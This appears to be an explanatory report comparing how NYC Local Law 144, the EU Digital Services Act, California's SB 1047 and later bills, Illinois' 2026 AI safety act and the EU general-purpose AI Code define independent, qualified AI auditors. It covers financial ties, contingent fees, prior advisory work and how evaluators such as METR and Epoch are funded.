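# Who counts as an independent and qualified auditor under AI laws

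## Four legal texts and the audits they require

Several laws and codes on artificial intelligence require a company to let an outsider, usually called an auditor, check its AI system or its compliance with the law against set criteria and report a conclusion. Each text needs rules on who may do this work. A compliance officer about to sign a contract, or a regulator reviewing it later, needs to know whether a particular organisation may do a particular audit. That depends on the organisation's independence, meaning freedom from ties or pressures that could bias its judgment, and on its qualification, meaning the knowledge, skill, experience and security that the work requires.

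Four texts show how differently lawmakers define an independent and qualified auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to pick candidates. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. California's SB 1047 would have covered the developers of the most powerful AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 covers much the same developers, but only those that choose to sign. A firm that qualifies under one of these texts can fail under another, partly because the texts are drafted differently and partly because the work ranges from computing hiring ratios to probing a model for dangerous capabilities.

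### The model from financial auditing

Most of the ideas about independence in these texts come from accountancy. A company that sells shares to the public must have an outside accountant examine its accounts. Investors rely on the examination, but the company pays for it, so the accountant has a reason to please the company. In AI audits, likewise, the employer, platform or developer pays, and job applicants, users or the public rely on the report.

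Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if they judge without bias, a state of mind that outsiders cannot observe. They are independent in appearance if an outsider who knew their ties to the company would still trust their judgment. Appearance matters because a report that readers have good reason to doubt is of little use to them, even if it is correct. Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers both kinds of independence. An accountant fails it if they are incapable of objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they are incapable of it. An honest auditor whose spouse runs the client's finance department would fail the second test.

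Self-review, which means judging work that one did or helped to do, is a particular threat to independence. A consultancy that tuned a hiring model and then calculates the model's bias ratios is reviewing itself. Even honest reviewers tend to overlook in their own work whatever they missed the first time, and a bad finding would embarrass the firm that sold the work. The same problem arose in financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of US public companies from selling those clients certain non-audit services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems.

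Some of these rules borrow from financial auditing almost word for word. New York City's rule uses the SEC's phrase about objective and impartial judgment. The DSA's limit of ten consecutive years with one auditor matches the basic limit in EU law for auditors of listed companies and banks. Illinois, which enacted its own audit law in 2026, requires "generally accepted auditing standards", the name American accountants use for their own rules. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. But financial auditors also work within a system of licences, examinations, detailed standards and public inspectors, and the drafters of AI rules had no such system to rely on.

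### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated employment decision tools, meaning software whose scores or rankings substantially help decide whom to hire or promote. These users, not the tool's developer, must have the tool audited. According to *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023), a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public, and candidates or employees have received notice.

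According to the National Law Review, an audit under New York City's Local Law 144 must give each protected category's selection rate and impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward, and the impact ratio is that share divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The city sets no pass mark, so the auditor reports the figures and others decide whether they are acceptable. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) allows several employers that use the same tool to rely on one audit, provided that they give the auditor any historical data they have.

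The statute contains almost nothing on who may conduct a bias audit. It defines the audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor but does not define "independent auditor." The department, which enforces the law, defined the term in section 5-300 of its 2023 rule as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. The rule also lists a few ties to the tool, the employer or the vendor that disqualify a candidate.

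The rule has no equivalent of the SEC's reasonable-investor test, or any other general test of how an arrangement looks from outside, so a tie that is not on the list seems to count only if it actually impairs the auditor's judgment. The definition also requires no particular skill. One member of the public, commenting on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, argued that auditors were new players in this market and that the city should regulate them too. The rule took effect on July 5, 2023 without any licence or register for auditors.

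### The Digital Services Act

The DSA requires audits only of platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated by name. Under Article 37, reproduced in full in Prighter's *Independent audit*, they must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor checks compliance with all of Chapter III, which ranges from procedures for removing illegal content to yearly assessments of systemic risk, and with any commitments the provider has made under codes of conduct and crisis protocols. The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

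This is a far broader job than auditing an AI system, but in practice much of it concerns AI, because platforms use algorithms to rank posts, target advertising and moderate content. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which supplements Article 37, calls for audits of algorithmic systems to include testing them. It mentions chat functions built on large language models as something an auditor may have to assess.

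Article 37(3) sets the criteria for the auditor. The organisation must be independent of the provider and free of conflicts of interest. The article specifically bars related non-audit services, overlong tenure and fees contingent on the result. The organisation must also have proven risk-management expertise and technical competence, and be able to show that it is objective and works ethically, chiefly by its adherence to a code of practice or suitable professional standards.

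Article 4 of the delegated regulation requires the provider to check a candidate against these criteria before selecting it. If several firms share the audit, each must meet the independence and ethics criteria by itself, but they can meet the expertise criteria jointly. A small laboratory that understands recommender systems can therefore team up with a large accountancy firm that lacks that expertise.

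Some of the most useful detail, such as examples of services that compromise an auditor, is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Chapter III includes Article 37 itself, so the auditor must also assess whether the provider met its audit duties, including the duty to choose a suitable auditor. The European Commission recognized this conflict of interest, and recital 35 calls for rules specifying which audit the auditor should assess. As of December 2026, the DSA and the delegated regulation are both in force and bind providers directly, without national legislation.

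### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* never became law. It concerned "covered models", essentially those whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol against "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From January 1, 2026, they would also have had to retain a third-party auditor every year to independently audit their compliance with those duties. The auditor would have assessed the developer's conduct against the bill and the developer's own protocol, and would have considered only indirectly whether the model itself was dangerous.

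SB 1047 said little about who could serve as the auditor. It left most of the criteria to later regulations by California's Government Operations Agency, which had no reason to write them after the veto. A comparison of SB 1047 with the other texts is therefore largely a comparison with a delegation of power. Leaving the criteria to regulation suggests that the drafters thought 2024 was too early to fix them in detail in a statute.

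### The EU Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code, here its Safety and Security chapter) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 legally requires these providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until harmonised European standards exist. Providers that don't sign, including Meta, which announced its refusal in July 2025, must show by other adequate means that they meet the same duties.

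Article 55 does not itself require an outsider to examine the model, but signatories of the Code commit to having independent external evaluators test it in addition to their own staff. The commitment does not apply if the model is sufficiently similar to one the provider has already shown to be safe, or if the provider searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

An evaluator in this sense tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it gives real help towards a biological weapon or can carry out a cyberattack. Unlike an auditor, the evaluator need not give an opinion on whether the developer obeyed the law. The developer chooses and hires the evaluator. The timing of evaluations follows the developer's risk assessment of each model, especially before release, and there is no fixed yearly audit. An appendix lists the evaluator's required qualifications, and the glossary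 defines independence.

### State laws of 2025 and 2026

A year after the veto, California enacted a narrower law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom approved on September 29, 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address the developer's use of third parties to assess that risk, and the report that accompanies each new model must state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. SB 53 does not define a third-party evaluator. A developer could apparently use an evaluator with close ties to it, or none at all, and still satisfy this provision by accurately saying so.

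New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, also relies on disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no mandatory outside audit in either state's law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise groups both laws with frameworks under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. Because neither law requires an outside audit, neither specifies who may perform one.

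Illinois does have such a test. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The audit duty applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

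The core of the clause is nearly identical to SB 1047's: the developer must annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance. SB 1047 would have left the details to an agency, whereas the Illinois General Assembly wrote them into section 10(d) of the Act. In summary, the auditor

- must be a third party that works to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices;
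- must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models;
- may not have a financial interest in the developer, nor the developer in the auditor;
- may accept payment, but not payment that depends on the audit's results.

The audit report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them, and include the lead auditor's signature.

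The Act does not define "auditor" or "independent". Section 10(d) does not bar earlier advisory work, so a firm that helped write a developer's safety framework could apparently later audit compliance with it, as long as the report disclosed the conflict. The firm would then be reviewing its own work, since compliance with the framework is a large part of what the auditor must check. The Act also does not assign any state body to approve auditors. A developer that fails to get an independent third-party audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, so the developer bears the risk of choosing the wrong auditor.

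The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objected that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. The objection is fair in that there is no settled profession with its own standards for frontier AI. The competence clause slightly weakens the objection, because an audit firm can qualify by contracting for technical expertise it lacks in-house.

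California has begun to regulate AI auditors, through two bills that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, but it does not require developers to be audited. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, engages staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the party it assesses in its operations and management. An IVO may charge that party market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the results. The law gives developers a modest incentive to hire an IVO, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system a court may treat an audit to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive,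 evidence.

The other bill, AB 1405, has more force. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor must decline an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. This standard comes close to the accountants' test of appearance, closer than New York City's rule does. An earlier version of the bill instead barred an auditor from auditing a company it had worked for in the previous twelve months, and from taking a job there in the twelve months after the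 audit. The legislature replaced those fixed bars with the general standard, which covers more kinds of ties but gives a compliance officer less certainty about any one of them. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from parts of the bill, including its independence standards.

The Illinois and California timetables are poorly aligned. Developers already subject to the Illinois duty will have to start looking for auditors in January 2028, just as California's criteria for IVOs are due and up to a year before its registry has to open.

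## Checking financial ties

An auditor may own part of the company it examines, work for it, or get most of its income from the company's fees. Most people would accept an auditor who charged the company an ordinary fee but distrust one who owned half of it, so a test of financial ties has to draw a line somewhere in between. New York City's rule tests for a financial interest, the DSA for a conflict of interest, and the EU Code for financial dependence, while SB 1047 left the question to a state agency. The wording can change who qualifies, because an auditor can own shares in a company without depending on it financially, or the reverse.

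### Direct, indirect and material interests

Accountants use the term "financial interest" for a stake in a company, usually through ownership or debt. An auditor who owns shares in a software vendor has a direct interest in that vendor. If the auditor instead owns units in an investment fund that holds the vendor's shares, the interest is indirect, because the fund's managers decide what to buy and sell.

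An interest is material if it is large enough to matter to the person who holds it. Suppose an auditor has $200,000 in savings, part of it in a credit fund that has lent money to the vendor. If the vendor defaults, the auditor bears a share of the fund's loss. Losing $200 would hardly influence the auditor, but losing $60,000 might. The same stake can therefore be material for a junior tester but not for a wealthy partner.

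### Local Law 144: employment and shareholdings

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) does not count an auditor as independent if, "at any point during the bias audit", it has an employment relationship with an employer or employment agency that uses or wants to use the tool, or with a vendor that developed or distributes it. Nor is an auditor independent if, during the same period, it has "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in any of them. The department spelled out these restrictions in its second draft, in December 2022, after employers, law firms, developers and advocacy groups commented on the first.

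The word "material" applies only to indirect interests. Owning even one share in the vendor disqualifies an auditor, but having a pension fund that holds the vendor's shares does so only if the auditor's part of that holding is large. The rule defines none of these terms, so an auditor has to use accountants' definitions and hope that the department reads them the same way.

Both prohibitions apply only during the audit. An auditor who sells shares in the vendor on Friday and starts work on Monday complies, as does one who plans to buy shares after the results are out. The rule also doesn't define when a bias audit begins or ends. It could begin when the parties sign the contract or when the auditor first receives data. A careful auditor would sell any shares before signing and not buy any until the employer has published the results.

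The bars apply to ties with any employer that "seeks to use or continue to use" the tool, not just the one that ordered the audit. If 300 employers use a popular screening tool, then on a literal reading an auditor who owns one share in any of them is not an independent auditor of that tool. This could easily happen, because many employers can rely on one audit and many large employers have listed shares. An auditor of a widely used tool should ask the vendor for its customer list.

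The rule does not mention fees. A contract that paid the auditor a bonus for an impact ratio above 0.8 would not breach either bar, although the auditor would probably fail the general requirement to be capable of objective and impartial judgment. The rule also does not mention relatives or specify whether shares owned by one employee of a large audit firm count against the firm.

### The DSA: conflicts of interest and contingent fees

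Article 37(3) of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires auditing organisations to be independent from the provider and to "not have any conflicts of interest with" it or with "any legal person connected to that provider". It then lists three specific bars, but the words "in particular" show that the list is incomplete. The list doesn't mention shareholdings or employment, yet a firm that owned a tenth of the platform would plainly have a conflict of interest. The article covers more ties than New York City's rule but is less clear about the point at which each one disqualifies an auditor.

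The reference to connected legal persons matters because most of the largest platforms belong to corporate groups. A video platform's auditor may have no dealings with the platform company but owe money to its parent, or earn fees from a sister company that sells cloud services. Article 37 does not define "connected". In recital 7 of its delegated regulation, the European Commission suggests that the provider should review its past contracts with the auditor and the auditor's contracts with connected legal persons. The provider should also check every subcontractor.

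An organisation may not perform the audit for fees that are "contingent on the result of the audit". A fixed fee of €900,000 is allowed, but a fee of €700,000 plus €200,000 for a "positive" opinion is not, even if the auditor would have given that opinion anyway. A bonus for early delivery is harder to classify. It depends on the date, not the result, but a large one could lead an auditor to skip slow tests, and recital 11 of the delegated regulation warns providers against using contractual "limitations or incentives" to influence the auditor's choice of procedures or tests.

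The DSA sets no limit on how much an auditor may earn from one provider. Recital 8 of the delegated regulation expressly keeps statutory financial auditors eligible, so the firm that audits a group's financial accounts can also perform its DSA audit and collect fees for both.

Recital 92 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), lists non-contingent fees among the "core independence requirements". It adds that auditors should resign or abstain if their independence and technical competence is "not beyond doubt". This resembles the accounting concept of independence in appearance, because a doubtful tie is reason enough to step aside, even without proof that it influenced the auditor. However, a recital does not bind auditors by itself.

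The DSA also requires the audit report to contain a declaration of interests, and the official report template calls for documents that support the auditor's claim to independence. Under Article 7 of the delegated regulation, the provider and the auditor must annex their written agreement to the report, along with any other agreements or engagement letters about the audit. A regulator can therefore check the contract for a contingent fee. The public may see less, because the published version can leave out confidential information.

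### SB 1047: a test left to regulators

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the enrolled version of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and sent it to the governor. Section 22603(e) requires a third-party auditor, an "independent" audit, and adherence to "best practices for auditors", but the bill has no clause on the auditor's shares, loans, employment or fees.

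The Government Operations Agency would have issued binding audit requirements by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, to ensure, among other things, the "integrity" and "independence" of the process. It would have had to consider existing standards under federal or state law and those of self-regulatory bodies, so it could have adopted the accountants' rules on shareholdings and fees almost unchanged. The first audits were due a year earlier, in 2026, when developers would have had only the words "third-party", "independent" and "best practices" to guide them.

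Section 22603(e) also cites the wrong subdivision. It requires auditors to follow regulations under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6, which concerns computing thresholds, but the audit regulations are in subdivision (e).

Members of the bill's proposed Board of Frontier Models, who would have approved the regulations, could not have "a financial interest in an entity that is subject to regulation by the board", either when appointed or during their term. The bill did not apply this rule to auditors, though it could have. It did make auditors liable for civil penalties if they intentionally or recklessly violated the audit provisions or the later regulations.

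California's next attempt, SB 53, did not fill the gap. An early version would have required independent audits from 2030, but that requirement was among several provisions cut or narrowed in response to the bill's opponents, according to *SB 53*, a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### The EU Code: financial dependence

In its glossary, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an evaluator as "independent external" only if the evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or any of the developer's subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also be free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies".

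The Code's definition names finance first but doesn't specify which financial ties are barred, and it sets no percentage or period. An evaluation firm that itself owns €2,000 of the developer's shares would not ordinarily depend on the developer, so it could pass, although a single share would disqualify it in New York City. A firm that owns no shares but would close without the developer's fees would fail the Code's test but pass both of the city's financial restrictions.

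Contingent fees fall under the second half of the definition. If the developer pays only for a favourable finding, it can control the conclusion, so the evaluator is not free from control, whatever the size of the fee. The definition covers the evaluator's current position, so a financial tie that ended before the work began seems not to count unless the evaluator's own conflict-of-interest policy covers it.

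### Ties that the clauses can miss

Five common arrangements test the wording. The table leaves out SB 1047, which settles none of them.

| Tie | Local Law 144 | DSA | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fixed fee | Allowed | Allowed; the provider must pay for the audit | Allowed, short of dependence |
| One client supplies much of the income | No express bar | Possible conflict of interest | Fails if it amounts to dependence |
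| Free model access or computing credits | No express bar | Provider must supply what the audit needs | Developer must supply what the evaluation needs |
| Grants from a developer's investors or staff | No express bar | Possible conflict of interest | Depends on who the donor is |
| Job offer during the audit | Barred once there is an employment relationship | Possible conflict of interest | A matter for the evaluator's conflict policy |

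Free access to a model complicates any test of financial independence, because evaluators need access to do their work and running a large model thousands of times is expensive. The EU Code's appendix on model evaluations requires developers to give external evaluators adequate access, information and time, as well as "adequate compute budgets". After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Because the Code requires developers to provide these resources, accepting them can hardly count as the dependence it prohibits.

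Credits for the evaluator's own research are different, because without them the evaluator would have to pay cash. One way to distinguish these two kinds of support is to ask what would happen if the developer withdrew them. Any evaluator would have to stop testing that developer's unreleased models. If its unrelated research would stop too, the evaluator depends on the developer in the ordinary sense. The Code gives the EU's AI Office some information about this by requiring the developer to describe the access and other resources it gave external evaluators.

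When grants fund an evaluator, it isn't always clear which donors count as financial ties to the developer. The Code's definition covers dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries and its associates. Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of a developer and provides half of an evaluator's budget through a charitable foundation. The cloud company need not be a subsidiary or an associate of the developer, so the grant may fall outside the first half of the definition, even though the company profits if the developer's model sells well. The DSA's phrase "any legal person connected to that provider" could include a large investor, but Article 37 doesn't settle the point. Donations from a developer's employees fit none of these categories well. An employee is a natural person, not a legal person, but may own enough stock in the developer to care a great deal about the evaluator's findings.

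A job offer usually goes to one tester, not the whole firm. New York City's bar applies to an "employment relationship", which an offer does not create. If the tester accepts during the audit but starts work after it, whether the bar applies is arguable. Under the DSA, a firm that left the tester on the team would have trouble showing that it had no conflict of interest. The sensible response under any of the texts is to take the tester off the audit when serious talks begin and have a colleague recheck the work. A twelve-month ban on such moves would have been a firmer answer, but California's legislature dropped it from AB 1405.

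### A worked example: 30% of revenue from one developer

Suppose an evaluator has annual revenue of €4 million, of which €1.2 million, or 30%, comes from one developer. The fees are fixed, and neither the evaluator nor its staff own shares in the developer.

If the developer were the vendor of a hiring tool, neither financial bar in Local Law 144 would disqualify the evaluator. The €1.2 million in fees should not count as a "direct financial interest", because direct interests disqualify an auditor even when they are immaterial. If fees counted, a fee of €1,000 would disqualify too, and no paid auditor could qualify, which the department can hardly have meant. The evaluator must still exercise objective and impartial judgment, but the rule gives no guidance on whether relying on one client for 30% of its revenue impairs that judgment.

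If the developer is treated as the platform under the DSA, a fixed fee also satisfies the ban on contingent fees. The general bar on conflicts of interest is harder to apply. The platform has to check for conflicts before selecting the auditor, but it knows only what it pays, so it needs to ask for the auditor's total revenue. It should also add up payments from its whole group. If the auditor's revenue is €4 million, and the platform pays €0.8 million and its parent €0.4 million, the platform's share is 20% but the group's is 30%. An auditor who took recital 92 literally might well decline the work, since a reasonable outsider could doubt the auditor's independence.

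SB 1047 does not settle how to treat an auditor's dependence on a client's fees. Its requirement to follow "best practices for auditors" might have brought in the accountants' approach, but only if the agency or a court had decided that accountants' practices apply to AI audits.

The EU Code's test fits the example best but leaves room for argument, because it bars dependence without saying how much reliance counts as dependence. The percentage alone cannot settle this. Suppose the evaluator has costs of €3.6 million, mostly salaries, and would go from a surplus of €0.4 million to a deficit of €0.8 million if the developer left. If it has no reserves and no other clients waiting, it would then have to dismiss staff, so it is financially dependent in any ordinary sense. With reserves of €2 million, it could cover the deficit for two and a half years while it looked for new work, and its claim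 to independence would be much stronger. A compliance officer who wants to defend the choice later should therefore record the evaluator's reserves and other income as well as the developer's share.

Financial auditing rules treat fee dependence separately from shareholdings and contingent fees. EU Regulation 537/2014, which covers the auditors of listed companies and banks, and the international accountants' ethics code both treat prolonged reliance on one client's fees as a threat to independence, even if each fee is fixed and reasonable. Both measure reliance over consecutive years, so a single unusual year would not end an engagement. The DSA and New York City's rule borrow from accountancy, but neither includes a rule on fee dependence.

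### How evaluators fund themselves

Some evaluators set stricter limits for themselves than any of the four texts does. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, states that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals and, to a small extent, by a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. It also commits to reducing its conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which the legal texts do not rule out.

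METR does accept support in kind. It uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models for which developers normally charge by the amount of text processed, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes likewise wrote in an earlier post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that several developers gave METR ongoing free access even when it wasn't conducting a specific evaluation. Access for an evaluation is plainly acceptable under the EU Code, but free tokens for general research are closer to a grant. METR is still in a fairly strong position because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and tokens. No single company could end METR's research by withdrawing support, though each could prevent METR from testing that company's unreleased models.

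Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures and forecasts AI progress, lists contributions of $70,000 or more, with donors' names, in *Funders*. They include $22.7 million in general support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such a list helps outsiders judge independence and shows that donated income can be as concentrated as fee income. But a list of donations may leave out payments for commissioned work, which are the payments most likely to come from a developer.

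Epoch learned from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, how much the timing of disclosure matters. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development, but Epoch disclosed this only around the time OpenAI announced a strong result on it. Epoch replied to criticism that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role. Although the funding did not make the score wrong, readers had judged the benchmark without knowing that one of the companies it measured had paid for it.

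FrontierMath was not a legally required audit, and none of the four texts applied to it. Even if they had, most of their tests for financial ties would have missed the problem, because paying for a benchmark involves no shares, employment or fee that depends on a score. The DSA's declaration of interests would suit such a case better because the auditor must disclose ties in the same document as its conclusions.

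### Should the company under examination pay?

In *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021), the Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremism online, noted that platforms would finance their own audits. It asked lawmakers to separate auditing from consulting, so that the wish to keep advisory contracts would not give auditors "commercial incentives for positive audit results". The final DSA limits related consulting, but platforms still pay for their audits.

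A ban on contingent fees does not remove the incentive to write a mild report, because renewal can still depend on the result. If an evaluator earns €1.2 million a year from one developer and has a 90% chance of renewal after a mild report but 60% after a harsh one, the harsh report costs it an expected 0.3 × €1.2 million, or €360,000, in next year's revenue. A contract that offered €360,000 for a mild report would violate the DSA's independence rules, but the prospect of renewal can create the same incentive without being mentioned in the contract. The DSA's ten-year limit on auditing the same company allows nine such annual renewals.

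One argument for having AI companies pay their evaluators is that the work is expensive. Barnes explained that METR needs staff who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies, so it has to "compete with labs directly for talent". Donors may fund a few organisations at that level, but they have no duty to fund enough of them to test every major model before its release. Charging the company puts the cost on the business that creates the risk and profits from the product. The DSA does this by requiring audits at the provider's "own expense". Donors also have interests, and an evaluator that depends on one foundation may be slow to publish findings that embarrass that foundation.

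A strict ban on paying evaluators could also reduce outside testing under the EU Code. A developer may go without external evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint any that are independent and adequately qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. If every paid evaluator failed the independence test, developers could use this exception far more often and release models with only internal tests.

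The stronger objections are therefore to payment that the audited company can withhold or withdraw, and to payment so large that the auditor cannot afford to lose it. A central fund that collects the money and assigns the auditors would address the first problem. Researchers tested this approach with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. A limit on one client's share of an auditor's revenue would address the second problem, but it would exclude some small specialist firms in their early years, when a single contract can make up most of their income.

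## Checking past and current work for the audited company

An auditor that owns no part of a company and charges it an ordinary fixed fee may still have helped build or test the system it now has to judge. That earlier involvement can impair the audit because the auditor would be reviewing its own work, or because it hopes to be hired again by a client it already knows.

Self-review can affect even an audit as mechanical as New York City's, because the auditor still has choices to make. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lets an auditor leave out of the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the department's worked examples, about 2,600 people apply for a job, and 17 of them are Native American or Alaska Native women. Their impact ratio is 0.789, the only one of the 14 ratios for combinations of sex and race that falls below 0.8.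 US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An honest auditor might well exclude so small a group, but a firm that had tuned the tool would also have a motive to leave out a ratio that reflects badly on its own work. The published summary would have to include a justification for the exclusion and the group's selection rate, but not the ratio.

The hope of more work can lead an auditor to write a mild report even when the fee is fixed, and this incentive grows with how much business the auditor could lose. A consultancy that charges a company €200,000 for an audit and €1 million a year for advice has six times as much at stake as a firm that does only the audit.

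A waiting period of a year or so can reduce an auditor's hope of a new contract, because that hope fades once the auditor and the company stop dealing with each other. But waiting doesn't prevent self-review while the auditor's earlier work remains in the system. A firm that designed a hiring model's scoring formula in 2021 would still be reviewing its own work if it audited the model in 2026 and the vendor still used that formula.

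### What the four texts bar

New York City's rule disqualifies an auditor that "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool. This bar has no time limit, unlike the bars on employment and shareholdings, which apply only during the audit. A consultant who helped build a tool in 2019 is therefore apparently still barred from auditing it in 2026. Because the bar covers only the tool, this clause would not stop a firm that built a vendor's interview-scoring software from auditing the same vendor's résumé screener. The rule has no test for when an updated tool becomes a different one, which matters for products that vendors retrain every few months.

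Read literally, the word "using" has some odd results. A large consultancy that screens its own graduate applicants with a popular tool can never audit that tool, because it has been involved in using it. The word would also cover an auditor who runs the tool on test data, though the department can hardly have meant that, since the rule permits audits based on test data.

The DSA takes nearly the opposite approach, limiting its restrictions by time and subject matter. Under Article 37(3), an organisation must not have provided "non-audit services related to the matters audited" to the platform, or to any legal person connected to it, in the 12 months before the audit begins. It must also have committed not to provide such services in the 12 months after the audit ends. If an audit ends on 31 August 2027, the auditor cannot sell the platform help with the problems it found until September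 2028. Recitals to the European Commission's delegated regulation give examples of services that compromise an auditor, including consultancy on governance and software, and developing or maintaining relevant systems.

The same article bars an organisation from auditing a platform under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years. Because the audits are annual, the waiting periods of successive audits overlap. A firm that stays for the full ten years therefore cannot do related advisory work for the platform for about twelve years.

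SB 1047 had no clause on an auditor's earlier or later work for the developer and no limit on how long an auditor could serve. It left these questions, like those about financial ties, to regulations that California never wrote.

The EU Code also doesn't address past work or rotation, since its definition covers only the evaluator's current position. Having tested a developer's previous model doesn't make an evaluator dependent on the developer, and it seems more like useful experience for this kind of work. Self-review becomes a concern if the evaluator helped design the safeguards it now has to attack. The evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy could rule that out, but the Code doesn't specify what the policy must contain.

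### How New York City's definition changed

The city's first proposed definition would have let a vendor's own staff audit its tool. In June 2022, before the department had proposed any definition, Shea Brown, chief executive of the audit firm BABL AI, submitted a comment on the statute. In *Local Law 144 of 2021*, Brown (2022) asked whether an internal audit team would be independent enough, and whether one firm could sell both advice and bias audits to the same client. Brown pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's restrictions on non-audit work as a possible model.

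That September, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) defined an independent auditor as a person or group "not involved in using or developing" the tool and responsible for its audit. The definition was in the present tense and did not mention employment. In the notice's examples, a vendor conducted one audit with data it had collected from employers, and an employer conducted the other. In a comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), Mike Fetzer drew the natural conclusion that the auditor did not have to be a separate legal entity from the vendor or the employer, as long as different people did the auditing.

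Several commenters thought this too weak or too vague. Hickok (2022), in *Written Comments from Merve Hickok Regarding Proposed Rules*, asked whether an employer's internal auditors could be independent if they had used the tool to hire for their own department or had helped vet it before the employer bought it. Hickok did not reject internal auditors outright but wanted someone else to set the scope and rules of their audits. Otherwise, a vendor could choose the data, run the audit and decide what to report.

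Brown (2022), in *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021*, objected that the definition would let people under the same management as the developers do the audit, and would turn disputes about independence into disputes about words. Brown explained that "developing" in AI can mean only building, training and testing a model before release, or can also include procurement, deployment and monitoring. Some companies monitor a tool in use and send their data to the vendor, which uses it to improve the tool. Brown could not tell from the draft rules whether such a company was involved in developing the tool.

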